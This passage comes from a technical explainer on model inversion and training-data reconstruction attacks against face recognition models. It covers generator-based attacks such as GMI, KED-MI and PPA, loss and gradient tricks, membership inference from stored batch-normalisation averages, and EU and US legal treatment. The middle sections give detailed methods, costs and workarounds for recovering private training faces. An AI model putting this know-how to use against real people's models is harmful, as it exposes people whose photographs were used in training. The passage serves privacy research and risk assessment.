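which is always a mixture of the 40 weight pictures. A search that starts from black can therefore only produce mixtures of averaged photographs, and these tend to look like faces. The result is close to the first hard case, an average that people can recognise.

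### Why the same search gives noise on deep networks

A deep network has no such built-in pictures, and its slopes change from one input to the next. A modern backbone turns 37,632 pixel values into an embedding of 512 numbers, so near a typical picture there are at least 37,120 independent ways to change the pixels slightly with almost no effect on the embedding. The network was trained only on photographs, so nothing in its training prevents static from scoring as highly as a face. Gradient descent makes whichever change raises the score fastest, and that is usually a faint change spread over thousands of pixels rather than an improvement to a facial feature such as the nose.

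In the 2015 results, softmax regression had the highest error rate of the three models but gave the sharpest faces, while the perceptron gave only a faint outline and the autoencoder a blur. *The Secret Revealer* reports that attempts to invert even simple neural networks had failed to produce convincing results. Haim and colleagues report that searching over inputs without any prior usually produces noise. Later attacks avoid this by using a generative prior. The 2015 attack on the autoencoder was an early step towards this, since it repeatedly cleaned up the image during the search.

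### Recovering actual training photographs

In 2022, Haim and colleagues recovered actual training images from a network's parameters alone. Their method rests on a theorem about networks that sort inputs into two classes. If training continues long after the network has classified every training image correctly, the parameters $\theta$ approach, apart from their overall scale, a solution of

$$\theta=\lambda_1y_1g_1+\lambda_2y_2g_2+\dots+\lambda_ny_ng_n$$

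For training image $i$, $y_i$ is +1 or −1 depending on the class, and the gradient $g_i$ lists how the network's score for that image changes with each parameter. The coefficients $\lambda_i$ are zero except for images on the margin, the ones closest to the boundary between the classes. The parameters are a sum of gradients that each depend on one training image, whereas the weights in softmax regression are a sum of photographs.

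The attacker knows $\theta$ but not the images, so the attack starts with random images and random values of $\lambda_i$ and adjusts both until the two sides of the equation match as closely as possible. Each parameter provides one equation. Haim and colleagues used networks with about 4.1 million parameters and 500 small colour images from CIFAR-10. The images contain about 1.5 million unknown values, so there were more equations than unknowns.

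The researchers recovered dozens of slightly noisy images that closely resembled the originals. Ordinary inversion of the same networks gave only blurred or noisy representatives of each class. In a toy example with 20 points in a plane, the new method found all 20 and inversion found seven. But each network had trained for a million passes over its data, and the researchers picked out the good reconstructions by comparing them with the real training images, which an attacker would not have.

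*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023) relaxed some of these conditions. It extended the method to more than two classes and to a convolutional network, and recovered images from a training set of 5,000. More classes made recovery easier. With 500 training images, a ten-class network gave 101 good reconstructions and a two-class network gave 40, probably because more classes mean more images near a decision boundary. This is a little worrying for face recognition, which has thousands of classes.

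In *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024), Oz, Yehudai and colleagues attacked small classifiers that took their input from large public image models. They recovered the embeddings of training images, turned them into pictures, and found a way to pick out good candidates without the training set. Each classifier had trained on only 100 images of food, animals or plants. This is probably the most relevant result for face recognition, because a company that trains a small classifier on embeddings of its employees' faces would have a similar system, but the researchers did not test the attack on faces.

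The theory is less settled than the reconstructed images suggest. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proved that the equation has many false solutions. Two training images with the same label that activate the same neurons can be merged into a weighted average, and the equation still holds. If the training images don't span all possible directions in pixel space, there are infinitely many solutions, some of them arbitrarily far from the truth. The search then needs some knowledge of the data, even just the range of pixel values, to find real images. Refael and colleagues also found that longer training makes a network harder to attack, whereas Haim and colleagues had found that it improved the reconstructions.

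In *Data Reconstruction*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out when the solution is unique for some two-layer networks. A linear network reveals only a weighted sum of its training images. Networks whose neurons cube their input can reveal every image on the margin, but the proof requires at least $d(d+1)/2$ neurons for images with $d$ values. That is about 4.7 million neurons for a CIFAR-10 image and 708 million for a face crop. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, since Haim and colleagues reconstructed training images from networks with 1,000 neurons per layer.

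### Why large face models lie outside these results

The main obstacle to recovering a whole training set is the number of photographs. In *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025) found that full recovery takes more parameters than the number of images times the number of values in each image. They proved parts of this for a simple type of network and saw the same threshold in experiments, including one with residual networks trained on ten images. They suspect that full recovery is impossible far below the threshold, because the parameters can't hold that much information.

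MS1MV3 has 5.1 million photographs of 37,632 values each, or about 192 billion unknowns in total. A 100-layer ArcFace backbone and its classification layer together have about 113 million parameters, too few by a factor of 1,700. The model has less than 90 bytes per photograph, far too little to store a picture, but nearly five kilobytes per person, more than twice the size of a template. This is one reason why an attacker can realistically aim to reconstruct a recognisable face but not the full set of photographs.

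Faces are more alike than arbitrary images, which helps the attacker somewhat. In *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026) proved for the same simple type of network that the network size required for reconstruction depends on the number of dimensions the data occupy, which can be much smaller than the number of pixels. But a model with 113 million parameters trained on 5.1 million photographs has only about 22 parameters per photograph, while even an embedding has 512 numbers. The paper's method also needs the parameters from before training, which a stolen file doesn't normally contain. An attacker might have them if the vendor had fine-tuned a public backbone.

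*ImpMIA* (2025) describes the earlier attacks as limited to a few thousand images and mostly to simple networks, and uses the same equation for membership inference instead. None of this rules out recovering individual photographs from a large face model. Iurada and colleagues note that networks tend to memorise outliers, so an unusual picture might be recoverable even if the rest are not. A model fine-tuned on a few hundred customers' photographs is also much closer to the conditions of the successful experiments.

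### Cases outside research

There appears to be no public record of anyone inverting a face recognition model outside research. Security researchers treat it as a risk to prepare for. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing military image classifiers for vulnerability to inversion before deployment, in case an enemy captures one, but describes no such incident.

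The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that nobody has reconstructed a training face. An attacker with the parameters works on a private computer, where the model's owner cannot notice. But attackers often have little to gain, because a web search will find photographs of the celebrities in public training sets, and an intruder on a company's servers may find the original training photographs. The people most at risk are those in a private training set when the model trained on it has leaked without the photographs.

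### How the law treats a model that holds faces

Whether inversion is possible matters legally in the European Union because data protection law applies to personal data but not to anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. Under the Opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about the training subjects, either directly from the model or through queries, is insignificant. Authorities should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and the attacks to test for include model inversion, membership inference and reconstruction.

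A recognisable face would presumably be enough for a model to fail the anonymity test, since personal data need not be an exact copy of a training record. A checkpoint with an ArcFace classification layer would be very hard to call anonymous, while the status of a bare backbone would depend on how well attacks on it work. Later developments may make the answer depend more on who holds the file. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about comments passed to a consultancy, that pseudonymised data can be personal for one party and not for another that has no realistic way to identify the people. That November, the European Commission proposed writing a similar rule into the law.

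The US Federal Trade Commission took a different approach in its 2021 order against Everalbum, the company behind a photo storage app called Ever. According to the Commission, Everalbum had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their pictures, kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts, and used faces from users' photographs to develop face recognition technology. The order required the company to delete the photographs it had kept, the embeddings it had made without users' express consent, and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photographs. Because the case rested on how Everalbum had obtained and used the pictures, the Commission did not have to show that anyone could reconstruct a face from the models, and even a model that resisted every inversion attack would have had to be deleted.

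## Reconstructing faces through the classification layer

The 2015 attack on face recognition changed pixels directly, but on deep networks that kind of search produces noise that the model classifies as a face. Modern attacks search among the pictures a generator can make, using the target model's classification layer to measure how confidently it assigns each picture to a chosen training identity. Against research models with up to about 1,000 identities, several score above 90%.

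The scores below are attack accuracies as published. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that an evaluation model, a separate classifier trained on the same private photographs, assigns to the intended person. Ho and colleagues argue that this measure counts many pictures as successes even though they do not look like the person.

### The objective and one run

Most white-box attacks since 2020 look for the latent code $z$ that minimises $L_{\text{id}}(z)+\lambda L_{\text{prior}}(z)$, an identity loss plus a weighted prior loss. In the original version, the two losses are

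$$L_{\text{id}}(z)=-\log P_T(y\mid G(z)),\qquad L_{\text{prior}}(z)=-D(G(z))$$

where $T$ is the target model, $G$ the generator and $y$ the chosen training identity. The identity loss is 4.6 when the target model gives person $y$ a probability of 1%, 0.69 at 50% and 0.01 at 99%. $D$ is the discriminator, the network that learned to tell real photographs from generated ones during the generator's training. It gives realistic pictures a high score, so their prior loss is low. Later attacks replace one or both of these losses.

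At each step, the attacker backpropagates the gradient through the target model to the pixels, then through the generator to the code, and changes the code slightly. The parameters of both networks stay fixed. The attacker usually repeats the search from several random codes.

Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tracked each step of such a run against an ordinary classifier. As the classifier's confidence rose, the generated face moved steadily closer to the person's nearest training photograph, measured by a neural network's features. In the part of the code space they mapped, high confidence was limited to a small region around the target identity, so rising confidence was a reliable sign that the face was getting closer to the target. An attacker sees only the confidence, because measuring the distance requires the private photographs.

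### A generator trained on public faces

Jia and colleagues introduced this approach in *The Secret Revealer* and called it generative model inversion (GMI). They attacked classifiers of 1,000 people from CelebA, using 64-by-64-pixel pictures, and trained the generator on CelebA photographs of other people. An extra term in the generator's training favoured pictures whose internal features in the target model differed from one code to another. Each attack took 1,500 steps from each of five random codes and kept the result with the lowest identity loss. Their formula weights the identity loss by 100, which is equivalent to setting $\lambda$ to 0.01 above.

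The attack needed both the target model and the generator. Searching over pixels with the target model alone gave an attack accuracy of 0%, even though the target model assigned all the resulting patterns to the chosen people. Using the generator without the target model produced realistic faces of the wrong people and also scored 0%. Using both gave an accuracy of 28% on VGG16 (an older 16-layer design), 44% on a 152-layer residual network, and 46% on face.evoLVe (a network built for face recognition). A random guess would be right 0.1% of the time. These results are good evidence that the identity came from the target model, since the generator's training data did not include these people.

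Cutting the number of public identities from 1,000 to 100 lowered GMI's attack accuracy by only 6 or 7 percentage points. The kind of photograph mattered more. Training the generator on PubFig83, which has more people in sunglasses, lowered accuracy by 21 to 30 points. Rotating and cropping the public faces into a standard position recovered between half and two thirds of the loss. These scores appear to come from an easier version of the attack, in which the attacker also has a photograph of the person with the middle of the face masked.

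Jia and colleagues also proved a link between a model's usefulness and its vulnerability. If one model's predictions depend more on the sensitive part of a picture than another model's do, the best possible reconstruction from the first is at least as close to the truth. The proof assumes that the attacker already has a good idea of what faces generally look like. The result fits the higher scores on the more accurate networks, but later experiments, in which slightly less accurate models were more vulnerable, suggest that accuracy is probably not the only factor.

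### Generators trained for one target

GMI's generator learns what faces look like in general but very little about the features that the target model uses to tell people apart. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (Chen, Kahla and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with handwritten digits. The target model had been trained only on the digits 0 to 4, and the generator only on 5 to 9. When the attack was meant to reconstruct a 0, GMI tended to produce a 6. The target model classified it as a 0 because it had never been trained on 6s, but an evaluation model trained on all ten digits did not. GMI's attack accuracy was 8%.

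Their attack, KED-MI, uses the target model to train the generator. The target first labels every public face with its probabilities for the $K$ training identities. A stranger's photograph might get 60% for person 12 and 30% for person 80, because the stranger shares some of their features. The discriminator learns both to predict these probabilities and to tell real pictures from generated ones, so it has $K+1$ classes, the last for fakes. The generator learns to match the discriminator's internal features, which pushes it to keep the details that affect the target's predictions. Another loss term favours pictures that the target classifies confidently, since it is usually confident about its own training photographs.

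KED-MI also searches for a range of codes instead of a single one. It describes each person by an average code $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and makes codes by the rule

$$z'=\sigma\epsilon+\mu$$

where $\epsilon$ is fresh random noise. The attack adjusts $\mu$ and $\sigma$ until most of the resulting faces satisfy the target model. New noise then gives a new picture of the same person, perhaps with another expression or a beard.

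This raised attack accuracy from 8% to 68% on the digits and from 21% to 72% on the VGG16 face classifier. The two ideas contributed about equally, with the target-informed generator alone giving 43% and the range of codes alone giving 47%. The GMI figure of 21% is lower than the 28% in the original paper, probably because Chen and colleagues averaged over five reconstructions, while Jia and colleagues kept the best of five.

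The same paper shows that developers can make this attack more accurate by releasing several models trained on the same photographs. Attacking VGG16 together with the two stronger networks raised attack accuracy to 95%, from 81% for either of the stronger networks alone. A reconstructed face that all three models classify as the target person is less likely to depend on a quirk of one model.

PLG-MI, from 2023, trains a conditional generator, which takes an identity as input along with the random code. Training requires public faces labelled with the target model's identities, but the public faces show other people, so the attack gives them pseudo-labels based on which training identity the target model associates with each face. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, describe the result as a search organised by class. An attacker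 reconstructing person 12 starts among faces that the target model already associates with person 12, and the search for one person no longer interferes with the search for another.

Training a generator for each target takes time and makes the attack less flexible. This approach also works much worse when the public faces differ from the private ones. KED-MI's accuracy on VGG16 fell from 72% to 36% when the generator's training faces came from FFHQ instead of CelebA, and to 13% when they came from FaceScrub.

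### A ready-made generator

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) showed in *Plug & Play Attacks* that the attacker does not have to train a generator. Their attack, PPA, can use a publicly available StyleGAN2 model, and the same generator works against many targets. PPA searches over StyleGAN's intermediate code $w$.

PPA usually begins with 2,000 random codes. The target model scores each generated face and its mirror image, and the attacker keeps the 200 codes with the highest average score for the chosen person. The search then improves these 200 codes. At every step, it crops and resizes each face to resemble the target's training photographs, then adds a random crop so that the face has to score well in slightly different positions. Finally, the attacker makes 100 randomly altered versions of each of the 200 faces and keeps the 50 faces with the highest average scores.

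The target model gives nearly all 200 faces a score close to 1, including the bad ones, so the final selection checks which faces keep their high scores when cropped differently. A good likeness tends to keep its score, while a picture that exploits a quirk of the model tends to lose it. For a 101-layer classifier trained on FaceScrub, attack accuracy was 93.95% with the final selection and 80.46% without it. The published accuracy therefore describes the best quarter of the candidates. This is a fair measure of the threat because an attacker needs only the target model to make the selection.

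PPA drops the prior loss because its discriminator would pull the faces towards the generator's own training photographs and away from the private ones. The generator alone was enough to keep the pictures realistic. When Struppek and colleagues put the loss back, accuracy fell to 79.43%.

The next table compares the attacks under increasingly difficult conditions. The first two columns give Chen and colleagues' results on VGG16, and the third gives Struppek and colleagues' results on an 18-layer residual network at higher resolution.

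| Attack | Target: CelebA; generator: other CelebA faces | Target: CelebA; generator: FFHQ | Target: FaceScrub; generator: FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | 21% | 15% | 13.1% |
| KED-MI | 72% | 36% | 5.7% |
| VMI | not tested | not tested | 61.6% |
| PPA | not tested | not tested | 88.5% |

*Variational Model Inversion Attacks* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduced VMI, which treats inversion as a probability problem and aims for reconstructions that are both accurate and varied. VMI used the same StyleGAN2 model as PPA in this comparison, so the 27-point gap between them comes from differences in search and selection. KED-MI did worse than GMI. Struppek and colleagues suspect this is because tying the generator to one target favours misleading pictures when the public faces are too different.

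PPA produces images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, much larger than the target's training photographs, so most of the fine detail must come from the generator. The background and clothing must also come from the generator, because FaceScrub photographs show little beyond the face. A sharp reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the target model stored detailed information about the person.

### When the gradient vanishes

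Struppek and colleagues also changed the identity loss, because cross-entropy stops guiding the search once the target model is confident. Let $p$ be the probability assigned to the chosen person and $o_y$ the logit, the raw score from which the model computes it. The slope of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{id}}}{\partial o_y}=p-1$$

At $p=0.5$ the slope is −0.5, and at $p=0.99$ it is −0.01, 50 times weaker. The model can reach 99% confidence while the face is still wrong in important ways, because the face only has to look more like person $y$ than like anyone else in the training set. By then the slope is so small that further searching does little to change the face, and the result keeps many features of the random face it started from.

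The problem is potentially worse for an ArcFace model, because its scale of 64 pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1. If a face is 50 degrees from its own person's column and 70 degrees from a single rival's, the slope of the cross-entropy is about four billionths. Real training photographs end up about 30 degrees from their own person's column, so a search that minimizes cross-entropy could stall well before the reconstruction gets that close.

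PPA replaces cross-entropy with the Poincaré distance, a measure from hyperbolic geometry:

$$d(u,v)=\operatorname{arcosh}\left(1+\frac{2\|u-v\|^2}{(1-\|u\|^2)(1-\|v\|^2)}\right)$$

Here $u$ is the list of logits divided by the sum of their absolute values, and $v$ is a list with 0.9999 for the chosen person and 0 for everyone else. Suppose a model knew only two people and gave them logits of 8 and 2. The probability of the first person is 99.75%, so the cross-entropy slope on the first logit is about −0.0025. For the Poincaré loss, $u$ is (0.8, 0.2), still some distance from (0.9999, 0), and the slope is −0.125, 50 times as strong. With logits of 18 and 2, the cross-entropy slope shrinks to about −0.0000001, while the Poincaré slope is still −0.056. In PPA's tests on the 101-layer classifier, replacing the Poincaré loss with cross-entropy lowered attack accuracy from 93.95% to 76.02%.

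LOMMA, a 2023 method, solves the same problem more simply by maximising the logit itself. In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) write this loss as $-f_y(G(z))$, where $f_y$ is the logit of person $y$. The slope of the loss with respect to that logit is −1 at any confidence. LOMMA also uses extra models alongside the target to prevent the search from fitting the target's quirks. This resembles Chen and colleagues' attack on three networks at once, but LOMMA works even if the owner has released only one.

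A third option is negative label smoothing, a small change to cross-entropy that sets the desired probability slightly above 1. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) tried it in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*. With their setting of −0.05, the slope is about $p-1.05$, so its magnitude never falls below about 0.05.

| Confidence $p$ | Cross-entropy | Negative label smoothing | Logit loss |
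|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.5 | −0.55 | −1 |
| 90% | −0.1 | −0.15 | −1 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −0.06 | −1 |
| 99.9% | −0.001 | −0.051 | −1 |

The choice of loss has to be judged together with the step size. Smith and colleagues ran PPA with plain and negatively smoothed cross-entropy, and raised the learning rate (which sets the step size) tenfold. Against an undefended 152-layer network, the better of these two versions raised attack accuracy from 82.3% to 96.9% when the network was trained on FaceScrub, and from 45.9% to 69.5% on CelebA. Attacks with PPA's original settings had therefore substantially underestimated the leak, even from a model with no defence.

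### Why the search stays among faces

Peng and colleagues explain geometrically why a generator helps so much. The pictures a generator can make form a curved surface inside the much larger space of possible pictures. This surface has at most as many dimensions as the latent code has numbers. An attacker who changes only the code can reach only pictures on this surface.

The mathematics is a short application of the chain rule. Let $g$ be the gradient of the identity loss with respect to the pixels, and let $J$ be the table that lists how much each pixel changes when each number in the code changes. The gradient with respect to the code is $J^{T}g$. A small step of size $\eta$ against this gradient changes the picture by approximately

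$$\Delta x\approx-\eta\,JJ^{T}g$$

Each column of $J$ is a change that the generator can make, so $\Delta x$ is a combination of such changes. Multiplying by $JJ^{T}$ removes the part of $g$ perpendicular to the surface. It also stretches some of the remaining directions more than others, so it is not an exact projection.

Suppose a picture has three pixels and the code is a single number, and raising that number changes the pixels in the proportions (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the gradient with respect to the pixels is (1, 2, 10), a search over pixels would mostly change the third pixel, because its slope is the steepest. A search over the code computes 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 10 = 2.2 and changes the pixels in proportion to 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0), or (1.32, 1.76, 0). The third pixel stays the same because changing the code does not affect it.

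Peng and colleagues measured an alignment score, which is the length of the part of $g$ that lies along the surface divided by the length of $g$. In the example it is 2.2 divided by 10.25, or 0.21. Even a random direction scores about $\sqrt{k/d}$ for a surface with $k$ dimensions in a space of $d$ pixel values, or about 0.06 for a code of 512 numbers and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The gradients of ordinary classifiers scored only slightly higher than random directions throughout the attack. Nearly all of the pixel gradient is thus useless for drawing a face, which helps explain why the 2015 method produced noise on deep networks.

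One study tested the hypothesis that a model is easier to invert when its gradients lie closer to the surface formed by face images. It fine-tuned a face classifier to have such gradients, using 100 identities from CelebA.

| Alignment score | Accuracy on test photographs | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.175 (ordinary training) | 96.53% | 77.92% |
| 0.253 | 94.92% | 79.68% |
| 0.339 | 93.75% | 80.76% |
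| 0.406 | 91.80% | 69.72% |

The second and third models leaked slightly more than the first despite being less accurate, which Jia and colleagues' account based on accuracy would not predict. But this is fairly weak support for the hypothesis, since the increase was under three points and the fourth model leaked much less than the first. The fourth model's drop in accuracy seems to have outweighed its better alignment.

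AlignMI, a method based on the same idea, gave larger gains. It makes 50 slightly different versions of the current face by cropping, mirroring and rotating it, then averages their gradients. The noise partly cancels out because it differs between versions, while the useful part mostly remains. On FaceScrub, this raised PPA's attack accuracy from 81.51% to 93.76% for an 18-layer network and from 71.42% to 84.13% for ResNeSt-50. Runs took between 1.6 and 3.1 times as long. Adding random noise to the face instead of cropping it gave gains of only about two to five points. Better alignment may not fully explain the improvement. A face that scores well on the target model in 50 versions is also less likely to depend on a quirk of that model, which is why PPA already used random crops.

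### Faces outside the generator's range

Searching only among faces the generator can make also limits the attack. If the generator rarely or never makes faces like the chosen person's, the search will return the nearest face the generator can make. Two methods from 2024 address this.

StyleGAN builds a picture in stages. PPA changes only the code that controls these stages, while IF-GMI also changes the signals that pass between them, so it can make faces that no single code would produce. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, a 2026 study of defences, describes IF-GMI's pictures as more expressive and the attack as the best high-resolution one at the time of its release. The extra freedom also reduces protection from noise, since at the extreme the attacker would be searching over pixels again.

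PPDG-MI first runs an ordinary attack, then fine-tunes the generator on the resulting faces, using them as stand-ins for the private photographs. This makes the generator more likely to produce faces like those of the training identities, and the attacker then uses it to search again. The method depends on the first round being roughly right, because fine-tuning on faces of the wrong people would presumably make the next round worse.

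Newer attacks also use newer kinds of generator. SFMI, an attack from August 2026, uses flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise gradually into a picture by predicting, at each moment, how the picture should change. Its reported attack accuracy against an ArcFace model is 92.48%. This score isn't directly comparable with PPA's because an ArcFace model is closer to real face recognition than the ordinary classifiers in PPA's tests.

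Even scores for the same attack can differ widely between research groups. PPA's accuracy against an undefended 152-layer network trained on FaceScrub was 92.7% in the original paper, 85.9% in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 82.3% in Smith and colleagues' tests. On CelebA, it was 80.6% in the original paper and 45.9% in Smith and colleagues' tests. The groups trained their own target models, which probably accounts for much of the difference. A new attack's lead of a few points therefore means little unless the same researchers ran both attacks on the same models.

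### What the attacker must have

Reconstructing one person's face takes a modest amount of computing time. Struppek and colleagues needed about five minutes on one data-centre graphics card to make 200 candidate pictures of one identity, while VMI needed 35 minutes to two hours of preparation per identity. At five minutes each, reconstructing the faces of all 530 people in FaceScrub would take about 44 hours. The 93,000 people in MS1MV3 would take almost 11 months on one card, or about three days on a hundred.

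The attacker also needs a generator of similar faces. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) concludes that reconstruction quality depends on how strong the generative prior is and how much of the model the attacker can observe. For photographs of adults, a downloaded StyleGAN2 is usually good enough. With a generator trained on MetFaces, a collection of faces from artworks, PPA's accuracy against the 101-layer network fell from 93.95% to 75.04% on FaceScrub and from 82.96% to 37.14% on CelebA. Struppek and colleagues attribute this to MetFaces' lack of variety. People whose faces are rare in the generator's training data may be somewhat protected for the same reason.

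Reconstruction works better when the attacker knows how the target's training photographs were cropped. Leaving out the central crop lowered PPA's score by about nine points, and making the faces smaller than those in the training photographs lowered it by 13. The cropping is widely known in face recognition, where most developers align faces in the same standard way.

The attack also needs gradients from the target model, which a quantised model may not provide. Liu and Zhu ran PLG-MI against palm print classifiers with weights and internal signals rounded to 8-bit whole numbers. In one network the gradient was zero, because a small change in the input doesn't change a rounded value, and in the other the software could not compute a gradient at all. This blocks the attack as published, but the information may remain in the model. An attacker with the file could probably rebuild the network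 using the rounded weights and ordinary arithmetic, then compute gradients as usual.

The classification layer is the hardest requirement to meet, because deployed models usually lack it. Without it, the model has no output for person $y$, so the attacker can't compute $P_T(y\mid G(z))$ or the logit that replaces it in later attacks. Small classifiers built to recognise a fixed group of people do keep the layer, because they need it to make predictions.

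## Reconstructing faces from the backbone and its embeddings

Without its classification layer, a backbone has no identity outputs for attacks such as PPA to target. Its embedding space still has a region for each training identity, but the file does not record where these regions are. If the 93,000 people in MS1MV3 were spread evenly over all directions, a random direction would typically have a similarity of about 0.2 to the nearest of them, half the threshold of 0.4 in the earlier examples. Inverting that direction would probably give a face that belongs to nobody in the training set.

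The attacker still has the stored batch-normalisation averages and can compute every internal activation and gradient. The backbone may also respond slightly differently to faces from its training data than to new ones. An attacker who has someone's embedding from elsewhere, such as a leaked template, can use the backbone to search for a face whose embedding matches it.

### Membership inference from the stored averages

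In 2024, Huang and colleagues published what they believed was the first inversion attack on a face recognition model without its classification layer. It begins with membership inference. The attacker runs a photograph through the backbone and records the signals that enter certain batch-normalisation layers. Averaging each channel over the picture gives a list $\bar v_i$ for layer $i$, with one number for each of its $b_i$ channels. The mirror image of the photograph gives a second list $\bar v_i'$. The attack then measures how far their average is from the mean $u_i$ that the layer stored during training:

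$$d_i=\frac{1}{b_i}\left\|\frac{\bar v_i+\bar v_i'}{2}-u_i\right\|^2$$

Suppose a layer has three channels with stored means (0.5, 0.2, 0.1). A photograph gives (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and its mirror image gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.1). Their average is (0.5, 0.2, 0.2), which differs from the stored means by 0.1 in the third channel only, so the distance is 0.01/3, or about 0.003. The photograph alone would give a distance of 0.02.

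A classifier with a single layer followed by a sigmoid turns the distances from all the chosen layers into a probability that the photograph was in the training data. To train it, the attacker needs photographs known to be members or non-members of a model's training set. Huang and colleagues tested an attacker who has no photographs from the target's training set but can train a similar model on similar data. They split MS1M-ArcFace, a cleaned version of MS1M with 5.8 million photographs, into one half for the attacker and one for the owner, and split each half again into members and non-members. The attacker trains a "shadow" model on the members in the attacker's half, trains the classifier on that model's distances for members and non-members, and then applies the classifier to the target. The test used 60,000 members and 60,000 non-members, so random guessing would be right 50% of the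 time.

| Target model | Distance to means | Distances to means and variances | Distance to means, with mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers, ArcFace | 63.37% | 64.43% | 87.30% |
| 50 layers, CosFace | 62.56% | 62.25% | 82.93% |
| 101 layers, ArcFace | 71.19% | 71.29% | 85.04% |

Most of the success depends on the mirror image, while the stored variances add almost nothing. The target model was trained on about 1.45 million photographs, so no single one could noticeably shift an average over all of them. The signal presumably comes from how the whole network adapted to its training photographs. The paper does not say whether the researchers split the collection by person or by photograph. If they split it by photograph, some "non-members" were other pictures of people in the training set, and the test measured whether the model was trained on a particular picture rather than on any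 picture of that person.

An accuracy of 87.30% is also less useful when few of the photographs being checked are members. Suppose an attacker checks 10,000 photographs, of which 100 were in the training data, and the classifier is equally accurate on members and non-members. It flags about 87 members and 1,257 non-members, so only about one flagged photograph in 15 is a member.

An attacker who has some of the training photographs does better. With 0.01% of the training set, or about 50 photographs, the attack reached 91.50% accuracy against a model trained on CASIA-WebFace. An earlier method, which compares embeddings with those of known training photographs, reached only 52.28% with the same share. The paper does not state where the non-members in this test came from. If they came from another collection, the classifier may partly have learned to tell the collections apart.

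### Steering a generator without a target

The inversion stage follows PPA but uses the membership classifier in place of the classification layer. The attacker generates faces from random codes, keeps the tenth that the classifier rates most likely to be members, and improves their StyleGAN codes $w$ by minimising

$$L(w)=-\log\left[\frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{k=0}^{m}A\big(t_k(G(w))\big)\right]$$

Here $A$ is the membership probability, $t_0$ leaves the generated face $G(w)$ unchanged, and $t_1,\dots,t_m$ alter it slightly. The formula has no term for a particular person, so the attacker cannot choose whom to reconstruct. The search ends at any face that resembles training data in general, and the result has no name or label.

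This also makes success hard to measure, because there is no intended person to compare with. Huang and colleagues put the classification layer back for the evaluation and treated the person it predicted as the intended one. A reconstruction counted as a success if a separate evaluation model identified the same person. They tested this approach with PPA and Mirror, another attack that uses StyleGAN. The last column gives the average distance, in a network's features, from each reconstruction to the nearest training photograph of that person.

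| Attack | Success, first guess | Success, top five guesses | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA with the classification layer | 25.00% | 48.00% | 0.62 |
| Mirror with the classification layer | 11.32% | 55.66% | 1.16 |
| PPA without the layer | 10.00% | 27.50% | 1.48 |
| Mirror without the layer | 10.78% | 21.56% | 1.42 |
| Generated faces before the PPA search | 7.32% | 19.28% | 1.51 |

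As the last row shows, the two classifiers assigned the same identity to 7.32% of the generated faces even before the search, so the search contributed less than three percentage points of the 10%. It reduced the feature distance by only about 2%. The paper's sample reconstructions look convincing, but its procedure ranks the results by their similarity to real training photographs, which an attacker would not have. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a bare backbone reveals recognisable training faces, although its evidence for membership inference is much stronger.

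### Other traces of the training set

The attack needs stored averages, which some backbones lack. Vision transformers, which some newer face models use, normally rely on layer normalisation, which computes a fresh mean and variance for each input and stores neither. The membership inference test MINT doesn't need stored averages because it trains a small network on a backbone's internal signals. Öztürk and Marcel (2026), in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry*, report that MINT identified members with up to 90% accuracy on three 100-layer residual networks. MINT could in principle work on a transformer, and its output could probably steer a generator too, but the attacker would still be unable to choose whose face to reconstruct.

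Öztürk and Marcel themselves looked for traces in the embeddings alone. Training pulls each training identity's photographs together, so these people may form tighter clusters than strangers do. Given $k$ photographs of a person with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_k$, the simplest of their four measures is the average similarity between them:

$$\bar s=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

The researchers trained 180 models with different depths, loss functions, training times and numbers of training identities, from 1,000 to about 206,000. The number of identities mattered most: when members and non-members came from the same collection, the signal weakened steadily as more people were added to the training set. A vendor's model trained on a very large population should therefore reveal less through this signal than one trained on a small population. Comparing members with people from other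 collections made the signal look stronger than it was, because those photographs also differed in pose, age or quality.

It can be easier to find out which dataset a model was trained on than whether that dataset included a particular person. In *Have I Seen You?*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) trained 11 models, each on a different set of synthetic faces. For each candidate dataset, they averaged the embeddings of 500 identities and measured how similar the embeddings of 500 others were to that average. Training pushes the embeddings of different identities apart, so the similarity should be unusually low for the dataset the model was trained on. This method identified the right synthetic dataset for all 11 models.

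They also tried to identify the real photographs used to train each synthetic dataset's generator, and succeeded in six of 11 cases. Always guessing FFHQ would have done slightly better, since it was among the sources of seven of the 11 datasets. The first result is more useful to an attacker. If a backbone turns out to have been trained on a public collection, the attacker can download the training faces instead of reconstructing them by inversion. A private training set would not be among the candidates.

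### The classification layer as a table of templates

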